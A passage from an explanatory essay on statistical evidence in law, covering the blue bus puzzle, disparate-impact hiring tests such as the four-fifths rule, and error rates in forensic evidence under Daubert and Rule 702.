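If the preponderance standard means "above 50%", both examples meet it, yet most people are uncomfortable with a verdict for the plaintiff. Cheng quotes a federal appeals court that considered the same question in *Howard v. Wal-Mart* (1998). The court asked whether a jury should be allowed to find for a plaintiff who has only a statistic when the defendant offers no evidence, and wrote that "the law's answer is 'no.'"

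Refusing to find liability on statistics alone can lead to many mistakes. Suppose that Blue's buses cause 80 of every 100 accidents of this kind. A court that always holds Blue liable makes 20 mistakes, and a court that never does makes 80. The evidence is the same in every case, so the court cannot compromise between these policies. Either the producer's risk is 100% and the consumer's risk is zero, or the reverse. Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, starts from the premise that the most obvious purpose of a trial is an accurate verdict, and on that measure refusal does much worse. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, defends statistical evidence as sufficient even for a criminal conviction.

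The argument from total errors is much weaker for the rodeo. If the organisers sued all thousand spectators and won, the court would make 499 mistakes, compared with 501 if they lost. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, also objects that real cases do not begin with a defendant and then look for some vaguely specified thing he may have done. The bus case is the better test, and anyone who would find Blue not liable has to explain what justifies the 60 extra mistakes.

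### Whether the probability is really 80%

One explanation for denying recovery is that the 80% market share overstates the probability that the defendant owned the bus. Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the *Howard* opinion, pointed to the evidence that the plaintiff did not bring. A plaintiff who offers only a market share has either failed to investigate or found something unhelpful, perhaps that the bus belonged to a rival that couldn't pay damages. Once a court considers the missing evidence, the probability falls below 80%.

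This is a good reason for caution in ordinary cases, though failure to produce evidence can count against either side. The *Smith* opinion mentions no testimony from the driver of the 12:45 bus, whom the company could have called as easily as Smith could. The argument also fails if the plaintiff shows that there was no more evidence to find, as we assume in the hypothetical.

An unfinished draft, *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that a company running 80 of the 100 buses on a route has an 80% chance of having caused the crash only if every bus was equally likely to crash. Suppose instead that one of the two companies, and we have no idea which, has a dangerous policy that gives each of its buses a 5% chance of crashing. Exactly one bus has crashed. If the company with 80 buses had the policy, we would expect four crashes, and the chance of exactly one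 is about 7%. If the company with 20 buses had it, the chance of exactly one is about 38%. The probability that the larger company is responsible is then only 16%. If the policy gave each bus a 1% chance of crashing, that probability would be about 69%.

The draft accepts market shares as evidence where liability does not depend on anyone's bad policy. In its example, based on the American case *Kramer v. Weedhopper*, a defective bolt brings down an aircraft, and the manufacturer that supplied 90% of the bolts can be liable without fault.

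*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) gives another reason, developed for criminal trials, why group figures can mislead about a particular event. Suppose that people with burglary convictions commit 80% of the burglaries in an area and make up 1% of its population. A record is then about 80 times as common among burglars as among other people. But the burglary on trial was committed at a particular time and by a particular method, and records may be much rarer among people who pick sophisticated locks in wealthy streets by day. Without figures for burglaries like this one, Di Bello and colleagues argue, nobody can tell how strongly the record points to the defendant. They treat the gatecrasher case differently, because being in a rodeo crowd has only an incidental connection with wrongdoing. Their worry does apply to buses, since a company's share of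 a town's buses may differ from its share of the buses on one road at one in the morning.

These doubts show that 80% is often a bad estimate, but they do not solve the puzzle. The rodeo organisers picked their defendant at random, so 50.1% is the correct estimate for him.

### Causes, sensitivity and incentives

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence must have a suitable causal connection with the event it is supposed to prove. If a witness saw Blue's name on the bus, the name helped to cause her testimony. Blue's market share has no such connection, since Blue had 80% of the buses before the accident and would have had them whichever company's bus was involved. Her account matches most people's intuitions, but it is hard to say which connections are suitable. A motive is good evidence because it helps to cause the act, but a large fleet also helps to cause its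 owner's buses to be on the road.

In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a test of sensitivity instead. A finding is sensitive if the court would not have made it had the finding been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, Blue would still have run 80% of the buses and lost the case, so the finding against it is not sensitive. A finding based on eyewitness testimony is more likely to be sensitive, because the witness would probably have named the other company.

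Enoch and his colleagues doubted that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, and defended it by its effect on incentives. A rule gives people a reason to behave well only if good behaviour makes them less likely to be held liable. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo have not paid for a $20 ticket, and a court orders every spectator to pay $20. The gatecrashers end up paying $20 each and the honest spectators $40. At the next rodeo, nobody who expects the same ruling has a reason to buy a ticket.

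That seems right about the rodeo, but for buses the incentives favour using the statistic. If Blue has to pay for every accident in which nobody can identify the bus, each accident its drivers avoid saves it a judgment, so it has good reason to train them well. Its rival pays for none of these accidents. If the court refuses to use the statistic, neither company pays for them, and neither gains anything in court by preventing them. The remaining objection is that using the statistic is unfair to Blue, which pays for its rival's accidents as well as its own.

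### Comparing the two sides' stories

Another group of answers denies that preponderance means a probability above 50%. Allen and Stein's *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* defends the theory of relative plausibility, in which a court asks which side's explanation makes more sense, judging by its coherence, its account of causes and how much of the evidence it covers. A market share doesn't explain what happened on the night, and it fits the story that the bus was Blue's no better than the story that it was someone else's.

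The theory also avoids the conjunction paradox. Suppose a plaintiff must prove that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it by failing to deliver. If the two points are independent and each is 70% probable, the probability of both is only 49%, so she loses under a 50% threshold even though each point is more likely than not. Allen and Stein think this result is absurd. If the court compares specific stories instead, hers is more probable than each alternative. A contract without a breach has a probability of 21%, as does a failure to deliver without a contract, and the probability of neither a contract nor a failure to deliver is 9%.

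Cheng reaches similar results with probabilities. He treats the two errors as equally bad and argues that the plaintiff should win if her story is more probable than the defendant's. He adds that courts treat the two stories as equally probable before hearing the evidence, so the plaintiff wins whenever the evidence is more likely under her story than under the defendant's, which means a likelihood ratio above 1.

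Blue's market share would be the same, or nearly the same, whichever company's bus was on the road. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the plaintiff loses. The rodeo organisers lose too, because the number of tickets sold is no evidence of whether this spectator bought one. Testimony from a witness who saw him climb the wall would raise the ratio well above 1.

This explains the courts' decisions, but it starts the parties level and so ignores the base rate, as Cheng acknowledges. The organisers would lose even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid. Comparing specific stories can also wrongly favour plaintiffs. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove three independent points, each 60% probable. Her full story has a probability of about 22%, and the most probable single alternative about 14%, so she wins. In a hundred such cases, about 78 defendants would lose wrongly.

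*On the Significance of Batting Averages and Strikeout Totals* claims the opposite, that choosing the more plausible of two stories reduces errors no matter how implausible both are. This is true when the two stories are the only serious possibilities, but not when the defendant could be innocent in several ways.

Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, thinks that the two views are compatible. Relative plausibility describes the task of comparing explanations, and probability is one way to do it. If judgments of plausibility meet some basic consistency conditions, the plausibility of one explanation relative to another is the ratio of their probabilities given the evidence. This may settle the argument about method, but the blue bus problem returns because Lazic allows relevant and admissible base rates into the calculation. If Blue's market share is one of them, the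 ratio is 4 to 1 against Blue.

### Mock jurors and Mrs Prob's dog

The psychologist Gary Wells tested the puzzle on mock jurors in 1992. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reproduces his materials. A bus kills a dog belonging to Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind and cannot say whether the bus was blue or grey. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road. All the jurors read that Mrs Prob is suing the Blue Bus Company, but the evidence they receive varies.

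In one version, which gives only traffic figures, Blue runs 80% of the buses on the road. In the tire-track version, an investigator compares the tracks on the dog with the tires of every bus in the county, and they match eight of Blue's ten buses and two of Grey's ten. In the third version, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away wrote "blue bus" in his log ten minutes before the accident. His log is correct 80% of the time for buses of either colour.

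Participants gave similar probabilities whichever evidence they read, and nearly all put the chance that Blue was responsible well above 50%. But few held Blue liable based on the statistics, while far more did based on the attendant's log.

Jurors treated the tire tracks and the attendant's log differently, although the two are alike in several respects that philosophers and lawyers have considered important. The bus that hit the dog left the tracks, so the causal connection is there. If a Grey bus had hit the dog, the tracks would probably have pointed to Grey, so they are about as sensitive as the log. The likelihood ratio is 4 (80% to 20%) for both. Causation, sensitivity and the likelihood ratio may each be a good reason for a court to reject naked statistics, but none of them explains why ordinary people reject them.

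Wells suggested that it matters whether a juror who doubts that a Blue bus killed the dog has to reject some of the evidence. A juror who thinks a Grey bus did it must believe that the attendant was mistaken, but can still accept that the tracks match most of Blue's buses. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, repeated the experiment and, on Tripp's account, found against this explanation. They also found that jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a person's, so the preference is not specifically for human witnesses. The best-supported explanation was that jurors excuse Blue when they can easily imagine Grey doing it, but how easily they imagined this explained only part of the difference in verdicts.

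### Relative risks above two

Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, points out that courts often treat statistics as sufficient evidence in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals. The plaintiff has to show that the substance can cause her disease and that it caused hers. Cheng's ratio deals with the first question, because a good study is much more likely to find a raised risk if the substance is harmful than if it is not. The second question raises the same problem as the bus cases, because a tumour usually has no mark to show what caused it, and the plaintiff has only the figures for people like her.

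Many American courts use a rule of thumb here. The relative risk, RR, is the rate of disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If the unexposed rate is r, the exposed rate is RR × r, and the exposure has added the difference between them. As a share of all the exposed cases, this is

(RR × r − r) / (RR × r) = 1 − 1/RR

The share is more than half when the relative risk (RR) is greater than 2. If 10 in 10,000 unexposed people and 25 in 10,000 exposed people fall ill, the RR is 2.5 and the share is 60%. When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the court applied this rule to families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. The families had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk, and they lost.

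The rule counts only extra cases, which is a known flaw. A substance may also bring on a disease years early in people who would have developed it anyway. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 unexposed people fall ill during a study, and 15 in 10,000 exposed people. Under the formula, the exposure caused five of the fifteen cases, or 33%. If it also hastened the other ten, it harmed all fifteen people. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have made this argument since the 1980s. Even when the study is sound and the exposure protects nobody, the formula gives only the minimum share of cases that the exposure caused or hastened, so a relative risk below 2 does not show that causation is improbable.

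The rule also shifts errors abruptly. If 1,000 exposed patients sue and the formula is accurate, then at a relative risk of 1.9 the substance caused 474 of their illnesses, but nobody recovers damages. At 2.1, it caused 524 and everybody receives them, including 476 people whom it did not harm. A small change in the estimated risk, well within the uncertainty of most studies, moves all the errors from the patients to the company.

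### Market shares and samples

A court can avoid this jump by awarding part of the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her cancer on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills, so the burden of persuasion on that question moved to the companies.

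Suppose that 100 women each have damages of $1 million and one company sold 30% of the pills. Under the ordinary rule, the company pays nothing, because the chance that it harmed any particular woman is only 30%. Under *Sindell*, it pays each woman $300,000, or $30 million in all. That is roughly the harm its pills did, though most of the money goes to women it did not injure. In the blue bus case, with both companies in court, the same approach would make Blue pay 80% of every judgment and its rival 20%.

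Courts in several other states have rejected market-share liability because it makes companies pay people they may never have harmed. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court went further than California's and made a DES company pay its share even if it could prove that it had not made the pills in question. In *Justice in epistemic gaps*, Ross uses drug and industrial cases to argue that bare statistics can sometimes justify liability. He thinks it can be a serious injustice to send an injured person away because nobody can tell which member of a group harmed her, while critics of statistical evidence worry about unfairness to the defendant.

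The US Supreme Court accepted a different kind of statistic in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted overtime pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time. The workers' expert timed 744 videotaped observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. The workers applied these averages to a group of more than 3,000 people, and the jury awarded them about $2.9 million.

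The Court upheld the award by six votes to two. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that any of the workers could have relied on the sample in an individual lawsuit. A 1946 precedent allows employees to prove their hours by reasonable inference when the employer has failed to keep required records. The average still produces errors, since someone who needed ten minutes a day gets credit for eighteen and someone who needed twenty-five loses credit for seven. But Tyson, unlike the workers, could have prevented the uncertainty by keeping time records. Cohen's rodeo organisers have a weaker claim to the same help, because they themselves sold tickets without receipts.

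## Hiring tests: the four-fifths rule and statistical significance

Employment law gives a bare statistic more force than the courts in the bus cases did. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute against discrimination at work, lets a worker challenge a hiring rule that applies to everyone but excludes far more people of one race or sex than another. Lawyers call this effect disparate impact. The worker need not prove that the employer meant to discriminate. If the gap is large enough, the employer must justify the rule or be held liable.

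American law has two tests for whether a gap between groups' hiring rates is large enough to be evidence of adverse impact, and they can produce opposite results for the same employer. The four-fifths rule compares the hiring rates without accounting for the number of applicants, whereas the result of a statistical significance test depends heavily on that number.

### Who must persuade at each step

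The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs, although neither had much to do with how well people did the work. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men and 12% of its black men had finished high school. The trial court found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company and held that an employer must show that such a requirement is related to the job.

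In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate-impact cases harder to win. Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had pointed out that most cannery hands were nonwhite and most people in the other jobs were white. The Court held that they had to identify the specific hiring practice that caused the gap. It also reduced the employer's burden of justifying the practice to a burden of production. Once the company offered some evidence of a business reason, the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

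Congress overrode the ruling on justification in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 but kept the requirement to identify a practice. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department legal opinion, criticizes the doctrine but gives the same history. The 1991 Act requires each side to "demonstrate" its points, which it defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. The table shows who carries the burden of persuasion.

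| Question | After *Griggs* (1971) | *Wards Cove* (1989) | 1991 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the practice cause a disparity? | worker | worker | worker |
| Is it job related and necessary for the business? | employer | worker, once the employer has produced some evidence | employer |
| Would an alternative serve the employer with less disparity? | worker | worker | worker |

Even if the original test is job related, a worker wins by proving that a better alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

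Moving the burden matters more here than it usually does at a 50% standard, because there may be hardly any evidence. If an employer has never checked whether people with high scores do the job better, under *Wards Cove* it could still offer a plausible reason for using the test and leave the worker to disprove it, but under the 1991 Act it loses. The Act therefore gives employers a reason to check before anyone sues.

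Title VII therefore begins as a prohibition regime and comes to resemble a permission regime. An employer may use any test without prior approval until a worker proves that the test has a disparate impact. The employer must then justify the test to keep using it.

### A ratio and a number of standard deviations

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. For example, an employer that hires 45% of white applicants would have to hire at least 36% of black applicants to pass.

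The significance test comes from two 1977 Supreme Court decisions, both about intentional discrimination. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, about 79% of the people in a Texas county were Mexican American, but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand juries over eleven years were. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

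In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the size of the statistical disparity depended on the labour market used for comparison. A suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were black. In the suburban county alone, 5.7% of qualified teachers were black. Random hiring from that pool would have produced about 23 black teachers, so the shortfall was 1.7 standard deviations. With the city included, the share was 15.4%, the expected number was 62 and the shortfall was about 6.5 standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which labour market was appropriate.

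Lower courts carried this yardstick over to disparate impact. Suppose that n1 people apply from one group and n2 from the other, that the employer hires shares p1 and p2 of them, and that p is the share it hires overall. The gap in standard deviations is

z = (p2 − p1) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2))

The significance test divides the observed gap by the standard deviation of the gap that chance alone would produce. A cut-off of two standard deviations corresponds to an alpha of about 5%, and a cut-off of three to about 0.3%.

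### Twenty applicants and five thousand

Suppose a small firm has 20 applicants from each of two groups and hires 6 from one and 9 from the other. The rates are 30% and 45%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the firm fails the four-fifths rule. The overall rate is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, which makes the standard deviation of the difference between the rates about 15 percentage points. The gap is also 15 points, so z is about 1.0. A firm that treated the two groups identically would see a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

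Suppose a company has 5,000 applicants from each of two groups and hires 2,100 (42%) from one and 2,250 (45%) from the other. The ratio of the hiring rates is 0.93, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. But with so many applicants, the standard deviation of the difference in rates is only about one percentage point, so z is about 3.0. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than three cases in a thousand.

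The next table gives the probability that each rule flags the employer for a shortfall in the protected group. The hiring rates in the table are the long-run rates the selection procedure would produce, which nobody can observe directly. The results for 20 applicants come from the binomial distribution.

| Applicants per group | Long-run hiring rates | Flagged by the four-fifths rule | Flagged at two standard deviations |
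|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% and 40% | 28% | 2% |
| 20 | 30% and 45% | 66% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 40% and 40% | almost never | 2% |
| 5,000 | 42% and 45% | almost never | 85% |

Under the four-fifths rule, small employers face a high producer's risk. A small employer with a perfectly even-handed procedure has a 28% chance of failing, or about 55% if a shortfall in either group counts. Having more applicants does not always solve this, because the number hired also matters. With 200 applicants per group, an even-handed employer fails about 3.5% of the time if it hires 40% of them, but about 30% of the time if it hires 5%.

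In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated hiring and also found many false alarms when the groups differed little or not at all. Adding a significance test removed many of them.

The significance test shifts the risk of an undetected disparity to applicants at small firms. If a firm's procedure really hires one group at two-thirds the rate of the other, the test misses the disparity 86% of the time with 20 applicants per group. Under the four-fifths rule, applicants at large companies bear the risk instead. A three-percentage-point gap across 5,000 applicants means 150 fewer people hired, and the rule will almost never detect it.

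When the higher of the two groups' hiring rates is 45%, the four-fifths rule and the significance test are about equally strict at 240 applicants per group. With fewer applicants, the four-fifths rule is easier to fail than the significance test, and with more applicants it is harder. Lawyers for employers and workers can therefore usually guess from the size of the applicant pool which rule favors their side.

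Repeated testing is another source of error. If a company with no real disparities makes ten independent comparisons across different groups or jobs, it has about a 37% chance of finding at least one gap larger than two standard deviations.

A false alarm under either rule requires the employer to defend its test but does not make the employer liable. This smaller loss is a reason to tolerate more false alarms at this stage than in a final judgment. But a study that proves a test is job related can be expensive, and a small firm may find it cheaper to drop a good test.

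### When a real gap is too small to matter

A gap is statistically significant if it would be unlikely to arise by chance alone, and practically significant if it is large enough to be worth doing something about. Under the Guidelines, a gap that passes the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both senses. A gap that fails the rule might not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant.

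Federal appeals courts disagree about whether workers must prove practical significance. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 455 of 508 white candidates and 50 of 64 black candidates passed a written test for promotion to police sergeant. The black pass rate was 0.87 times the white pass rate, and the gap was 2.68 standard deviations. The Second Circuit found no disparate impact from the test, partly because the gap would have dropped below two standard deviations if two more black candidates had passed. That reason concerns the fragility of the statistical evidence rather than the size of the gap, which was 11 percentage points. At the white pass rate, about seven more black candidates would have passed.

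The First Circuit took the opposite view in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department tested officers' hair for cocaine every year. Over eight years, about 1.3% of the tests on black officers and cadets were positive, compared with just under 0.3% for white officers and cadets. The gap was far too large to be explained by chance, but more than 98% of each group passed, and the ratio of the pass rates was 0.99. The court held that a statistically significant gap was enough and that the workers did not also have to show practical significance.

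The four-fifths rule works poorly on data like Boston's, because the result depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. Black officers passed almost as often as white officers but failed more than four times as often, and those who failed could lose their jobs. A rule that compares only pass rates will miss nearly any harm that affects a small minority of the people tested.

The case also shows why the later steps matter. When it returned to the First Circuit in 2016, the court accepted that the hair test was job related. But it held that a factfinder could conclude that follow-up urine tests for officers who tested positive would have served the city just as well, with fewer false positives and less disparity. A cheap second test might have lowered the risk to innocent officers without missing more drug users.

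### Whether the doctrine goes too far

The strongest reason for disparate-impact liability is that intent is hard to prove. Duke Power segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, yet the trial court found no discriminatory intent. If workers always had to prove intent, many employers like Duke Power would win, and the consumer's risk would fall on applicants whom a useless test had rejected. The doctrine also covers requirements adopted without malice that keep people out for no good reason.

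Critics reply that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear a lawsuit over disparities in their hiring will hire by race to avoid them, which is also discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that the city had violated Title VII because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. A defender can say that *Ricci* already forbids what the critics fear, but the office says the case proves that employers feel this pressure even when they would not have been liable for disparate impact.

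The strength of the pressure depends partly on the test for a disparity. The small firm in the example above could pass the four-fifths rule by hiring 8 people from the disadvantaged group instead of 6. That would be much easier than doing a validation study under the Guidelines, which is the usual way to prove that a test is job related. The office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements for such a study, depending on its type. The significance test would not have flagged the firm at all. So for small employers, much of the quota objection is to the four-fifths rule and expensive paperwork, and an agency could fix both without giving up the doctrine. Large employers would still feel the pressure, because the significance test flags even small gaps in their hiring.

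The office wants a more drastic change, reading Title VII to cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose. The office also presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, the kinds of requirement the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*, are job related. The employer would formally keep the burden of justification that Congress gave it in 1991, but that burden would be so easy to meet that the worker would in effect have to prove the practice irrational.

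The worker would also have to prove that any alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account, and would lose if that point is "reasonably debatable". A party can normally win a debatable point under the preponderance standard, so the office is raising the standard of proof as well. It relies partly on *Wards Cove*, although the 1991 Act requires courts to take the meaning of an alternative practice from the law as it stood the day before that decision. The office answers that courts should prefer a reading of the statute that avoids conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but courts don't have to accept its view of where that conflict lies.

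### The federal retreat and what remains

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review pending cases and consent judgments that relied on them. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights objects in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to undo remedies that plaintiffs have already won.

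The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate-impact cases within about a month and stopped funding state agencies that brought similar claims, according to the National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026). Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) mentions a reported instruction to discharge all disparate-impact complaints by 23 September 2025. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can have built-in biases.

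Other departments rewrote their rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules in December 2025. The Transportation and Labor departments followed in June and July 2026, as Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) describes.

Federal agencies are also dropping the Guidelines. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its rules in July 2026, and the Labor Department's version for government contractors lapsed in October. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its own version, the one that matters most to private employers. The agency scheduled the rule to take effect in January 2027. On 28 October the commissioners voted two to one to withdraw the EEOC's 2012 guidance on criminal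 records, which advised employers against rejecting everyone with a conviction (Duane Morris, *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote*, 2026).

None of these steps repeals the 1991 Act. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not bind courts, and workers can still bring disparate-impact suits under Title VII. As the National Law Review points out, an employer without the Guidelines still has to prove that a test is job related, but no longer has their instructions for doing so. Some audits of AI hiring tools may also rely on the four-fifths rule, and their users will have to decide whether to keep it.

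Workers can also rely on state law. Fourteen state attorneys general said in joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. New Jersey has included it in rules that cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois will include it more broadly in its employment law from June 2027. These laws may be challenged, since the executive order also directed the U.S. attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state law on the subject (National Association of Realtors, 2025).

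Workers may find it harder to meet their burden of proof, even though the law on who bears it has not changed. To prove a disparity, they need to know the race and sex of applicants and hires. The EEOC plans a separate proposal to end the Guidelines' record-keeping duties, which could remove the main federal requirement to collect such data on applicants. It has also moved to abolish the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. The final rule went to the White House in November, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

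The government still uses such figures. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) describes federal agencies requesting workforce data to prove intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court used statistics for the same purpose in *Castaneda* and *Hazelwood*.

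## Forensic evidence: error rates as a condition of admission

In an American trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. The judge makes this decision before the jury applies any burden of persuasion, because jurors can weigh only admitted evidence. A prosecutor may lose a strong case if the judge excludes the evidence tying the defendant to the gun. A jury may convict someone on the word of an expert whose method nobody has properly tested if the judge admits the testimony.

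Much forensic evidence depends on an examiner's visual judgment. The examiner compares a fingerprint or bullet from the crime scene with one from a known finger or gun and decides whether they have the same source. Because no formula produces the answer, a judge who wants to know whether the method works has to ask how often examiners get it wrong.

### What the judge must find

Federal judges take their test for admitting expert testimony from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). The families of two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of the drug Bendectin. The company's expert reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. The families responded with eight experts, who relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and unpublished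 recalculations of the published data.

The lower courts rejected the families' evidence because its methods lacked "general acceptance" in their field, as required by *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced this rule, and that the trial judge must instead check whether an expert's method is scientifically valid and bears on the facts in dispute. Justice Harry Blackmun suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether any standards control its use and how widely the field accepts it. The families got another hearing under the new test but lost because they could not show a relative risk above 2.

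Blackmun added in a footnote that the judge should decide these preliminary matters by a preponderance of the evidence. The judge has to be more than 50% sure that the method is reliable, not that the expert's conclusion is right. But Blackmun did not say how low an error rate must be for a method to count as reliable, so a judge might be 90% sure that examiners err in 5% of comparisons and still not know whether to admit their testimony.

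Many judges later applied a weaker test. They treated gaps in an expert's data, or careless use of a method, as matters for the jury, and admitted the testimony if a reasonable juror could accept it. Under that test, an expert might testify even if the judge saw only a 30% chance that the expert had applied the method properly. Since 1 December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

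In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), the reporter of the committee that drafted the change traces it to a 2016 telephone call from Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic science for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule and use that as an excuse for a long note on forensic standards. The reporter told him it could not. The committee later rejected a separate rule that would have required empirical studies showing that a forensic method is accurate. It also dropped a proposed ban on experts overstating their conclusions, which the Justice Department opposed. It did agree on a note to the amended rule asking judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate "where possible".

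Formally, Rule 702 bars an expert from testifying until the party calling her has shown that she is reliable. In practice, it can work more like a rule that admits experts unless the other side shows they are unreliable. The advisory committee's note does not require a judge to make any finding unless the other side objects, and the committee's reporter concedes that most courts have kept to their precedents despite two critical scientific reports. A defendant's lawyer who wants to exclude a familiar method therefore has to object, often against earlier rulings that admitted it.

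### Mistakes at the filter

A judge who screens experts can admit an unreliable method or exclude a reliable one. Blackmun accepted that screening would keep some juries from hearing "authentic insights and innovations". Under Kaplan's formula, a preponderance test gives the two mistakes equal weight, although they are seldom equally bad.

In a civil suit, a plaintiff usually loses without a trial if the judge excludes the plaintiff's only expert, whereas a defendant can still cross-examine a wrongly admitted expert and call his own experts. This difference favours admitting doubtful testimony, and Blackmun recommended both remedies for "shaky but admissible evidence".

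In a criminal trial, the prosecutor usually offers the fingerprint or bullet evidence. If the method used to analyse it is unreliable, an innocent defendant bears the harm of admitting it. Harlan's reasoning in *Winship* would then support a stricter test for the prosecutor's experts than for the defendant's, but Rule 702 applies the same test to both. The prosecutor's burden of proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt could make a stricter test unnecessary, but only if jurors can recognise a weak method. The committee's note says they may lack the specialised knowledge to do so. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part in *Daubert*, had similar doubts about judges and objected to making them "amateur scientists".

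### How researchers measure the error rate

A 2009 report for the National Academy of Sciences concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been shown to connect evidence consistently with a particular source. In 2016 PCAST held that only "black-box" studies could show whether subjective comparison methods are valid, as Khan and Carriquiry explain in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022). PCAST found only a few such studies and asked for more, according to *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies in forensic science* (2019).

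In a black-box study, researchers test examiners on pairs of items whose true sources the researchers know, and record the examiners' answers but not their reasoning. An examiner who thinks an item is good enough to compare may answer "identification" (same source), "exclusion" (different sources) or "inconclusive". The false positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that examiners call identifications, and the false negative rate is the share of same-source pairs that they call exclusions. A false positive can help convict an innocent person, and a false negative can help clear a guilty one.

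Researchers from the FBI and Noblis, a research organisation, published the best-known fingerprint study in 2011. They gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) lists the study's false positive rate as 0.17%, not counting inconclusive answers, and its false negative rate as 7.5%. Examiners were far more likely to miss a true match than to declare a false one, which is the balance a criminal court would want. Other fingerprint studies in the same list had false positive rates between zero and 2.3%, but most used far fewer pairs.

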